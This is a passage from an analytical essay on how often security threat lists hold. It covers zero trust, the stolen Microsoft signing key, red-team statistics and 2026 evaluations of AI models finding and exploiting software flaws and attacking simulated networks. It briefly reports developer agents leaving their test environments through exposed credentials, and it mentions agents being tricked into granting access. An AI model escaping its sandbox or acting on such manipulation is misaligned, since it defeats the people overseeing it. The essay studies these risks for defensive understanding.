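| Logs in from elsewhere with the clerk's password | Gets in if the VPN asks only for a password | Fails without the security key and a known device |
| Takes over the clerk's laptop instead | Is inside the network | Can use what the clerk can use |
| Looks for other systems | Can contact most of them | Finds most of them behind gateways |
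| Tries the personnel database | Can attack it directly | Is refused, and leaves a log entry |
| Copies payment records | Succeeds | Probably succeeds |

Rose and colleagues concede that someone with a valid account and its owner's device may still reach whatever the owner can reach. Zero trust therefore does not protect the payment records unless the intruder behaves oddly enough to trigger an alarm.

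The gain is in the other systems. Suppose the bank has 200, the clerk needs eight, and each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the intruder can exploit over the network. The chance that at least one is open to attack is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87% on the old network, and

1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 8% under zero trust.

It makes no difference whether the flaws are new instances of a known class or belong to a class nobody has described. But the calculation assumes that the gateways are secure. If all 200 gateways run the same software, one flaw in it could expose everything behind them.

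Attackers will also choose more carefully which accounts to steal. An administrator may have access to 150 of the 200 systems, so stealing that account undoes most of the benefit. Rose and colleagues warn that the tool for editing the access rules is a target, because it shows which accounts are worth stealing.

### Evidence from breaches

There is little public evidence that zero trust reduces harm. Osborn and colleagues believed that BeyondCorp had "substantially improved" Google's security, but gave no figures on break-ins. They did report that more of the company's devices had the latest patches, as a side effect of better inventory data. In 2020 Rose and colleagues wrote that the field still needed ways to compare zero trust's success with that of older strategies. An audit of federal agencies can show whether they met their targets, but not whether intruders did less damage as a result.

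Organisations that adopt zero trust probably also spend more on security in general, so simply comparing their breach rates with everyone else's would mislead. A better test would give the same red team one stolen account in each of two similar organisations, one with zero trust and one without, and count the systems it reached in each. HACMS did something close to this for a single aircraft by starting the red team inside the camera's compartment.

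The closest regularly published statistic is dwell time, the number of days an intruder goes unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time, all cases | 14 days | 11 days |
| Victims who found the intrusion themselves | 52% | 43% |
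| Median time before the first intruder hands access to a second group | 22 seconds | More than 8 hours (2022) |

The median was 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a news digest. Zero trust and ransomware, whose users announce themselves, both spread during those years, so the fall can't be credited to either without more data. Mandiant (2026) attributes the latest rise largely to intruders who hide in devices at the edge of the network. None of these figures separates zero trust networks from others, and they leave out undetected intrusions, as the breach data does.

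The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases of North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired under false identities. Zero trust is weak against a hired impostor because the impostor has a genuine account and a company laptop.

Attacks on edge devices provide some indirect support for zero trust. VPN devices and routers sit where the strongest defences went under the old model, and Kutscher reports that intruders use them to read passwords and data passing through. Encrypting all internal traffic, as NIST recommends, would leave intruders much less to read.

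### The stolen Microsoft key

Checking every request makes the system that checks them a very valuable target. When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system usually issues a token, a digital pass that other services accept in place of another login. The identity system signs each token with a secret key. Anyone who steals this signing key can issue tokens in any name, and the security key in step 2 would not stop them.

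In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did this with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the group read e-mail at 22 organisations and in more than 500 people's accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. US officials link the group to the Chinese government, and Google has linked it to the group behind Aurora.

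Two mistakes together let the group use the key to access almost any account on the service. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed, and later that year it stopped replacing such keys altogether after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's mail service checked tokens let it open corporate and government mailboxes too.

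The State Department detected the intrusion a month after the first known access, while Microsoft had not noticed it. The department's staff had written a rule, named "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the applications reading each mailbox with the usual pattern, so it needed no description of the attack. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the department could run it only because it paid for a premium licence that included the necessary log. Few if any of the other victims had that licence.

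Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key, including one that involved a quantum computer able to break its encryption. When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had done it.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". After Aurora, Google began recording the tokens it issued wherever it could, so that it could reject any others. It also automated the replacement of keys and shortened the life of many tokens. Amazon and Oracle had designs that limited what a stolen credential could do. Forged tokens were a known danger that Microsoft had not dealt with adequately. The other companies' measures would have worked even if no one knew how the thief got the key.

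Attackers also get around the checker by talking to the people who run it. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, voice phishing was the second most common way in, at 11%. Some groups call help desks to get past multi-factor authentication, which is the call-centre branch of the bank's attack tree. Others steal tokens that a service has already issued, so they don't have to log in.

Rose and colleagues also warn that a compromised policy administrator could approve connections that the rules forbid, and that an attacker who knocked it offline could stop the whole organisation from working. Attackers might also, they warn, trick the AI and other software agents that help run such networks into granting access. Google prepared for the core to fail by letting a very small group of staff restore the system from a log of past changes, so the company has to trust those people.

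### Detection, containment and repair

Assumed breach drops the assumption that defenders can keep intruders out, but it makes several others. The first is that somebody will notice the intruder. BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network devices, has stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Companies commonly delete their logs after 90 days, which would erase the record of how the intruder got in long before anyone found them.

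The second is that the limits on access are tight. Some software needs wide access to do its job, as Orion did in the SolarWinds attack, and a policy engine would have approved much of its activity. Where the limits are loose, alarms may come too late, since a second criminal group can now be at work within seconds of the first break-in. Microsoft contained Storm-0558 once it revoked the key, but the group switched almost immediately to phishing for the same mailboxes.

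The third is that the victim can rebuild. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now attack backups, identity services and the software that runs virtual machines, so the victim must pay or start again. Mandiant advises companies to keep backups that nobody can alter, outside the main login system. It is much less certain that people could recover this way from a superhuman AI. Even against human spies, rebuilding restores only the systems, and the State Department could not get back the 60,000 messages stolen from it.

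## AI systems as attackers in 2026

Nearly all the attackers in the cases so far were people, but in 2026 AI systems began to break into software and networks with the skill of expert hackers. They might succeed by using kinds of attack that nobody had described, or by trying familiar kinds faster and more cheaply than people can. The first would support the argument from hackers to AI much more strongly than the second.

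### Old flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about fifty organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, access so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. The researchers put the model in a container cut off from the internet, along with a program and its source code, and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. The researchers gave each copy of the model a different file so that the copies wouldn't all find the same flaw,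 and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

Three of the flaws had survived for 16 years or more:

| Software | Age of the flaw | Kind of flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Miscalculated number | Crash the machine from a distance |
| FFmpeg, which many video services rely on | 16 years | Memory corruption | Crash the program, and probably little more |
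| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Buffer overflow | Take full control of a file server over the internet |

The FFmpeg flaw is a real example of the rare bad input in Yudkowsky's calculation. Testers had fed the program millions of randomly generated videos without triggering it, because it appears only when a single frame is split into far more pieces than any normal video uses. The model could read the code and work out which input would trigger the flaw.

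The run that found the most serious OpenBSD flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and also produced several dozen lesser findings.

Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for FreeBSD with no human help after the first request. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws but almost never exploited them alone. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer by themselves.

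In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layers of protection stopped it from exploiting any of them. Starting as a user already on the machine, it did gain full control by chaining two to four flaws. It also found memory corruption in a virtual machine program written in a memory-safe language, in a section where the usual checks are off, but couldn't build a working exploit from it.

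Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences which only make an attack tedious will lose much of their value, because a model can keep working through tedious steps. They expect hard barriers to keep their value, and their examples include hiding the kernel's location in memory. That example is a little odd, because several of the model's Linux exploits used one flaw to find the location and another to do the damage.

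### Turning patches into exploits

A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and machines without the patch stay open to attack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000, while a skilled person would historically have needed days or weeks. In a later Anthropic test of the same skill, the AI produced its first result after 31 minutes and triggered 18 of 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, which is a step short of exploiting them.

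OpenAI has done this on a larger scale. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and produced working exploits for 948 of them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit, and produced one exploit about every two minutes.

In the earlier invented example for Allodi and colleagues' model, criminals who paid $10,000 for a new exploit switched to it in less than two days, and at $1,270 they would switch after about five hours. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's exploits work only for someone who already has an account or foothold on the machine. But the organisations Verizon studied took a median of 43 days to fix a catalogued flaw completely, so an exploit that takes half an hour or even a day to write leaves attackers almost all of that time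 to use it.

The flaws were public, and a defender who had applied the patches would have been safe from them, so none of this involves any grade of surprise.

### Doubts about Mythos

Carlini and colleagues write that the model relied on well-understood techniques, and that only the specific flaws and the ways it combined them were novel. They take little comfort from this, since most human hackers also reuse known kinds of attack.

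Their method was also unlikely to find a new class of flaw. They looked mainly for memory-safety flaws, partly because an automatic tool can confirm that such a flaw is real. A model searching for one old class will mostly find new instances of it. The model did find other kinds, including ways to log in without a password, but these are familiar to web programmers.

In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown selected successes without saying how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but those reports had already been filtered. Schneier and Lie added that the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. In a comment on the essay, Clive Robinson argued that such systems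 can find more flaws of known kinds but could find truly unforeseen ones only by chance.

By autumn, public models could also exploit software flaws. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW used one to build an attack on the Chrome browser in six days. The attack chained three flaws and could run an attacker's code on a Windows computer. Google has fixed all three.

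### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Breaking into a company takes more than finding a flaw in one program. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the other skills with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, where AISI deliberately left a route for the attacker to find. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that human professionals need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company systems on its own once it had access to the network.

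AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI had planted the routes, so these results showed that models could carry out a long attack but not that they could find a way in that the network's designers had missed.

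### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, does test that. It simulates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders followed many standard defensive practices, including threat modelling. They did not plant any weaknesses, so any way in had to be one they had overlooked.

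AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run. Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July | None | | |
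| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of solving it 12 times out of 12, so Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 78%. Its success rate on another network could be quite different.

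AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the range's builders had thought it would "hold for a lot longer". The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sky News that nobody had expected a solution until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so that forecast may have been wrong by only a couple of months.

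The models found and followed what the NCSC calls a complex attack path, with several steps. AISI was more struck by how the models searched for it. They treated the network as an open problem, formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. OpenAI's top danger rating for hacking, "Critical", covers models that can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

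Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test was easier than a real break-in. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. Automatic controls protected the network, but no security team was watching. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login credentials.

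That mistake turned the exercise into an assumed-breach test. The HACMS red team also started inside, in the quadcopter's camera software, and had not escaped after six weeks. The difference is probably due mostly to the targets. A small, formally verified kernel separated the quadcopter's compartments, and a company network has no such barrier between its parts.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI's result for the same model appears to contradict this, though the two evaluators may define "hardened" differently, and AISI's setup mistake may have affected its result. Irregular also tested how well the model avoided detection, and it scored only 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can solve Zero Energy might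 therefore still be detected in a monitored network.

The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on the same day. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's view that the latest models could "possibly – perhaps likely" compromise some British company networks, especially poorly protected ones. The NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable and doesn't think AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. It wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours, and considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

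### What the NCSC saw in real attacks

A week earlier, the NCSC had given a calmer account of what attackers were doing. It had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, usually red-team software running on cheap open models or on illicitly resold access to better ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The tools search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run, so they can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. They are also noisy and easy to detect. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

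At least one attack is an exception to the pattern. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to exploit a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical scans. They gained full control of a university's server, and no patched version of the tool existed.

According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), developers have also disclosed that their own agents left test environments and reached outside systems, and in most of the cases from the summer the agents used basic means such as exposed credentials.

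The NCSC's November finding and AISI's December finding are compatible because they concern different systems. AISI estimates that open models trail the strongest models by four to six months, so the agents that criminals ran on open models in November were roughly as capable as the best models of May to July. GPT-5.6 Sol, the July model in AISI's tests, failed on Zero Energy. The NCSC expects open models to reach the level of the Astra models during 2027. Like every count of real attacks, the NCSC's finding covers only the attacks that somebody noticed.

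### Grades of surprise

| Result | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD | New instance | Kinds of error that programmers have known for decades |
| Exploits written from patches | None | The flaws were already public |
| XBOW's attack on Chrome | Probably new instances | Three separate flaws in a heavily studied browser |
| The flaw in MONAI Label | Probably a new instance | An unknown flaw in one program |
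| AI-assisted attacks seen by the NCSC | None | Known weaknesses that defenders had left open |
| Zero Energy | New instance or omitted class | Experts modelled the threats and missed a route |

Zero Energy is the hardest case to grade. "Original research" describes how the models worked, and a person can do weeks of original research and find only an ordinary flaw. The result is still a clear failure of a threat model, because competent people, with outside review, tried to leave no way in, and two models found one the first time the range was used.

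Attack routes are hard to anticipate partly because they can combine familiar steps in an unfamiliar order. If a network has 100 minor weaknesses, there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four of them. Nobody can review that many combinations, and a defender who rates each weakness separately may call them all harmless. A model that works around the clock can follow up the promising ones. But each chain needs all of its steps, so removing one weakness breaks every chain that depends on it. Lists of familiar weaknesses therefore keep much of their value, provided that defenders act on them, including the entries that look minor.

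The best candidates for a new class of attack come from cryptography. One is the symmetry that Mythos Preview found in the HAWK signature scheme. The others are flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in deployed methods, which outsiders can't assess until the companies release the details.

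## How often threat lists have held

The table compares all eight cases, from ordinary company breaches to the AI attackers of 2026. Some defenders had listed attacks, while others had stated the attacker's powers or the assumptions their defence relied on.

| Case | What defenders listed | What broke it | Grade of surprise | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company breaches | Attacks | Mostly known flaws, stolen passwords and phishing | Mostly none | Nobody records it |
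| ATT&CK catalogue | Techniques that attackers had already used | About 14 additions a year | Mostly omitted classes | A year-old copy lacks about 2% of entries |
| Processors and memory chips | Assumptions about how chips behave | Rowhammer, Meltdown, Spectre | New class, narrowly | About 4 years (Rowhammer) to two decades (Meltdown) |
| Trusted suppliers | Attacks by outsiders, with suppliers assumed honest | Stuxnet, SolarWinds, XZ Utils | Mostly omitted classes | Until someone tried |
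| seL4 and HACMS | A property to prove, and its assumptions | Nothing inside the proof; a faulty geofence outside it | None for the kernel | No reported escape up to 2021 |
| Cryptography | The attacker's powers and a hard problem | SIKE: an old theorem. Wi-Fi: a step the proof left out. AES: nothing | SIKE: new class. Wi-Fi: omitted class | SIKE 11 years, Wi-Fi 12, AES 25 so far |
| Zero trust | What each person may do | Microsoft's stolen signing key | None, a known danger | 7 years after Microsoft made the key |
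| Zero Energy | Attacks the builders and reviewers foresaw | A route of several steps | New instance or omitted class | Stopped a July model, fell to two later ones |

Something went wrong in every case in the table, although seL4's own separation held. The cases therefore support the first premise of the argument from hackers to AI, that skilled attackers have often beaten threat lists. But the table doesn't show how often threat lists fail, because most of these cases became well known when something broke.

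Whether the second premise holds, that attackers got in by means the lists lacked, depends on which lists we mean. If we mean the lists defenders were using, it holds for the chips, the trusted suppliers, Wi-Fi, SIKE and probably Zero Energy, but fails for most ordinary breaches and for Microsoft's key, where the danger was familiar. If we mean the best list anyone could have written from public knowledge, it clearly holds only for the chips and SIKE, and even for Meltdown a hint had been published five months earlier. Gaps in the defenders' lists show that competent people leave things out, but only gaps in the best possible list show that more care would not have helped them.

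### The missing denominator

It would be useful to know what share of threat lists hold when a skilled attacker goes after them, but nobody does. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 organisations each have a threat list and skilled attackers target 100 of them. The attackers get past 40 lists, the victims notice 20 of those intrusions, and newspapers report five.

| What an observer counts | Failure rate |
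|---|---|
| Cases in the newspapers | 5 of 5, or 100% |
| Noticed intrusions among all organisations | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| Lists beaten among those attacked | 40 of 100, or 40% |

The last row is the one we want, and real observers know neither of its numbers.

We learn nothing about a threat list from a system that no skilled attacker has tried to breach. The SolarWinds attackers, for example, never followed up on most of the Orion customers who downloaded their backdoor, so those customers' defences may have been excellent or terrible. Undetected attacks also make lists look better than they are, just as they make breach data understate novel methods.

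Successful defences are the hardest to count, because a blocked attacker often leaves no sign. KAISER, a change to operating systems, is a rare case we know about, and only because researchers later published Meltdown, the attack it blocked. We don't know how many other defences have stopped attacks that nobody has described.

### Claims that no observation can refute

Even perfect records could prove only that systems were insecure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, notes that a successful attack shows a system was insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, since the attack may come tomorrow. No number of uneventful years can therefore refute the claim "this six-character password will be guessed". Even the fifteen years that Herley had used a six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer without incident do not refute it.

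We can show that a defensive measure isn't enough by finding one system that had it and was broken into, but to show that it isn't necessary, we would need a system that lacks it and will never be broken into, which we can't observe. The weaker claim that the measure improves security is also hard to refute. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks, so equal outcomes don't show that lifeboats are useless.

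Engineers can check whether a system meets every goal in its threat model, but Herley points out that this doesn't test whether the goals are sufficient or necessary. An attacker who steps outside the model can break a system that meets them all, which shows that the goals were insufficient, but nothing can show that one of them was unnecessary.

New attacks can add items to a list of security precautions, but no evidence can remove them. The full list can become impossible to follow even when each precaution makes sense alone. Herley's example is the rule that people should use a different password for every account. With 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords, a person has to remember 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits, plus about 525 bits (log₂ of the 100! possible orderings) for which password belongs to which account. The total of 4,525 bits is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 places of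 π.

"No list can anticipate a clever enough attacker" is a claim of insecurity in Herley's sense. A list that has held for 25 years doesn't refute it, because a clever enough attacker may not have tried yet. The claim could still be true, and Yudkowsky's reasoning about search gives a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on counting breaches. But people who believe it should be wary of treating each new breach as confirmation when no year without a breach could count against it.

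Herley's remedy is to say in advance what would prove a security claim wrong, for instance by attaching a date or a condition. Brent's forecasts of factoring records did this, and the later ones proved wrong. People in Britain expected Zero Energy to remain secure until 2027, and that also proved wrong.

Herley distinguishes two kinds of assumption in security proofs. If a designer wrongly assumes that an attacker can't solve some problem, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. But if the designer wrongly assumes that an attacker can do something, such as copy the password file, nothing will ever reveal the mistake, and the extra protection stays forever. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same philosophy of science, proposing that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories did and Imre Lakatos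 thought mathematical theorems did. TLS 1.3 roughly followed this course. The field has no settled standard, and Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* found little clarity about what "scientific" security research would mean.

A complaint on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, is that people get no credit for correctly dismissing a possible attack, because the dismissal looks obvious afterwards. They also lose nothing by warning of an attack that never comes, because others forget the warning within a few years. The safest course for a professional reputation is therefore to list everything that could go wrong and take credit for predicting whatever does. On this view, security people notice failures far more than successes, and AI safety has inherited the habit.

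The complaint is plausible but unsupported by data, and others have the opposite incentive. Spies hide their successes, companies avoid announcing breaches, and people tend to defend systems they built.

### Red teams as the nearest thing to a base rate

Red teams solve part of the counting problem because they know how many systems they attacked and how many they got into. The best-known results come from the Pentagon. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 on weapons under development. Testers had found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons.

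Most of the methods were simple. One team of two people got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Several teams used default passwords that they found on the internet and that nobody had changed. Another exploited flaws reported in an earlier test, after the programme had fixed one in twenty of them. Operators often noticed nothing. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and on another system the intrusion alarm was always red, so operators had stopped paying attention to it. The auditors also describe a system that kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access.

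Many officials nonetheless told GAO that their systems were secure. Some had no test results to support this and instead pointed to a list of installed controls. Others objected that the testers had more information than a real enemy would. Test organisations and the NSA replied that real enemies don't face the testers' limits on time and money. Most tests lasted days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours.

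These results are old, and the Pentagon has since changed its rules. The latest figures are in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the department's independent office for operational testing. In the year to September 2025, the office assessed the survivability of 12 systems and judged six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. The failures were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities. In the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems, or 30%, were survivable.

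The rise from 30% to 50% could easily be luck. If the true rate were still 30%, a group of 12 would include six or more survivable systems about one time in eight. Survivability also covers missiles, jamming and chemical weapons, so neither figure measures hacking alone.

DOT&E also ran more than 70 cyber assessments of military commands and services that year and observed that red teams were finding it harder to break in and stay in. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, an earlier DOT&E report had noted the same trend but added that the improvement wasn't keeping pace with foreign attackers. The summary in DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, covering 2019, warned of a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and hostile states. If the teams are falling behind, their failures to break in are weaker evidence that the defenses would stop those states.

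DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, gives the commands their results in classified form and doesn't publish how many of these attacks used known methods, but its public remarks suggest that many did. It reported that in 2023 "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio had disrupted critical missions. The year before, it wrote that years of its assessments had confirmed the zero trust assumption that intruders are already inside the network.

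Outside the military, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team tests on organisations that provide essential services. In August 2026 it published the results of two simultaneous tests. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the targets were a water utility and an organisation in the government services sector, and that the red team used nearly identical methods on both. SC Media's *CISA red team finds critical infrastructure vulnerabilities* adds that these methods included logging in with default credentials.

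The red team took full control of both networks. Staff at the water utility isolated the affected machines within minutes. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the other organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), that organisation's defenders had received alerts but largely let the attack continue.

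Two earlier tests ended similarly. In one, CISA's team moved between several sites of a large organisation whose security CISA called mature (CISA, 2023). In a 2024 test, the team reached the dashboard for industrial equipment and a domain controller, the server that manages logins on a Windows network (CISA, 2024). The team got in through a remote-control program that another company had left behind after its own security test, according to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024).

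The red team got deep into all four organisations, in at least three of them through well-known weaknesses. If CISA chooses the most instructive tests to publish, the general success rate is lower than four out of four. Even so, the results from CISA and the Pentagon suggest that a competent team usually finds a way into a large organisation.

Red-team results provide little evidence of how often a fully enforced threat list would hold. GAO notes that testers are short of time and look for the easiest way in. In Schneier's attack tree, this means that a red team tests the easiest branch and stops. If a default password works, the test doesn't show whether the team could have invented a new attack.

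### Conditions under which lists held

The defences that lasted tended to have four things in common. None of the four was enough by itself.

| Condition | Where it helped | A case that met it and still failed |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow interface | Attackers on AES can do little but choose inputs and read outputs | Bleichenbacher's attack, which needed only a server's error messages |
| A stated property in place of a list of attacks | seL4's proof covers every program that could run on the kernel | Wi-Fi's key exchange, whose proved property stayed true during KRACK |
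| True physical assumptions | Servers running the altered Orion with no internet access were safe | SIKE, which fell to mathematics alone |
| Long public testing | AES has survived 25 years as a standard | OpenBSD, whose public code contained a flaw for 27 years |

An interface includes everything the attacker can observe, so a designer who counts the intended outputs but forgets errors, timing and power use will think the interface is narrower than it is.

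A stated property helps if it is the property people want. Wi-Fi users wanted their messages to stay secret, but the stated property covered only the secrecy of the key. The stated property for the HACMS geofence also differed from what people wanted.

Physical assumptions can become false even if the software doesn't change. A threat model for memory chips that was correct in 2008 was wrong a few years later because of Rowhammer. Pentagon teams found other physical gaps in 2025, when they carried out nine break-in exercises. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reports that weaknesses at several sites would have let an intruder go on to attack the computers.

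How much public testing finds depends on who does it and how hard they look. Thousands of programmers could read OpenBSD's code, but far fewer had a reason to study the lines that contained the flaw.

Elliptic-curve cryptography may be the most troubling counterexample because it met all four conditions. Its interface is small, its designers state what it should protect, its mathematics doesn't depend on the hardware, and experts had studied it for decades. If Valsorda's reading of the NSA's warning is correct, it has failed anyway, though it would have lasted far longer than any company's list of attacks, and its replacement was already in use. Meeting all four conditions seems to give defenders decades of protection and time to prepare, but not permanent security.

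Few defenders can meet these conditions for a whole organisation, but a company can meet most of them for selected parts. The HACMS researchers did this by putting seL4 between an aircraft's camera and its controls.

### Three ways a list fails

The one-time codes that a bank texts to its customers can illustrate three kinds of failure. If nobody considered that a thief might talk a call-centre clerk into registering a new phone, the bank's threat list was incomplete. If the list included that trick but the bank never trained its clerks, the bank failed to act on a good list. If a thief persuades the phone company to transfer the customer's number, every clerk may have followed the rules, but the bank wrongly assumed that only the customer could receive the texts.

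The threat list failed at XZ Utils because it left out a malicious maintainer, and an incomplete list probably explains the failure at Zero Energy too. Adding the missing threat would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

Failure to act explains the compromise of Microsoft's signing key, the default passwords in CISA's tests, the nineteen unfixed flaws in the Pentagon's tests and most of the breaches in Verizon's data. Longer lists can make this worse. Herley argues that evidence can add precautions but never remove them, which would leave defenders with more than they can carry out and no good way to rank them. He cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed greatly about which advice to ordinary users mattered most.

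Rowhammer, Meltdown, Spectre, the break of SIKE and the SolarWinds attack all exploited false assumptions. SolarWinds customers, for example, trusted signed updates. One false assumption can undermine many defences at once. Even if an operating system checks every request correctly and encrypts every file, Meltdown can still read the unencrypted data from memory.

The boundary between incomplete lists and false assumptions isn't sharp, since after an attack anyone can restate a false assumption as a missing entry ("the processor leaks discarded work"). The difference matters before an attack, because defenders can add an entry only once someone has thought of the attack, but they can sometimes remove an assumption without knowing how it might fail. The 1992 proposal to give each level of secrecy its own processor removed the assumption that Spectre later broke, and hashing passwords removes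 the assumption that the password file will stay secret.

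## Why human hackers may understate a superhuman AI

The fourth premise of the argument from hackers to AI is that a superhuman AI would be at least as inventive as human attackers. Nobody can test this directly because no such system exists. But human hackers have limits that an AI might not share, so the security record may understate what a superhuman attacker could do. The strength of this point depends on which limits matter and how well defenders could cope with an attacker that lacked them.

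### When skilled search costs almost nothing

Most human attackers never show how inventive they could be, because they stop at the easiest method that works. AI systems are already making skilled searches for attack methods much easier, so attackers may have less reason to stick to known techniques.

Even so, attackers may not need new methods. Cheap search also lowers the cost of old ones, and if every cost falls by the same factor, the cheapest method remains the cheapest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief can get into a bank through the call centre for $240, through an unpatched flaw for $5,000, or through a new class of attack for $2 million. If AI divides every cost by 100, the options cost $2.40, $50 and $20,000, so the thief would still use the call centre.

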